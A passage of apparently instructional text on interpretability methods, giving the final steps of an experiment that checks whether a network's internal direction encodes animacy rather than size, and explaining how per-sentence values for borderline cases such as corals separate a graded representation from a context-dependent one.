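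5. Repeat the third and fourth steps with only small objects, only large ones, and only familiar ones. The boundary for animacy should stay where it was, while any boundary for size should move.
6. Push every object along each direction at ten or more strengths, up to the typical distance between real activations. Measure the result in every later layer as well as in the output, and compare it with pushes of the same length in random directions. This shows whether the network uses the direction, and in which layer any step first appears.
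7. Repeat everything in other layers and in networks trained from other random seeds.

Borderline cases can show which description fits if one looks at the values for single sentences as well as their average. If corals have an average value halfway between animals and stones, the network may represent them as half alive. But it may also treat them as animals in a sentence about feeding and as stones in a sentence about building a reef, in which case the values for single sentences form two groups, with hardly any near the average.
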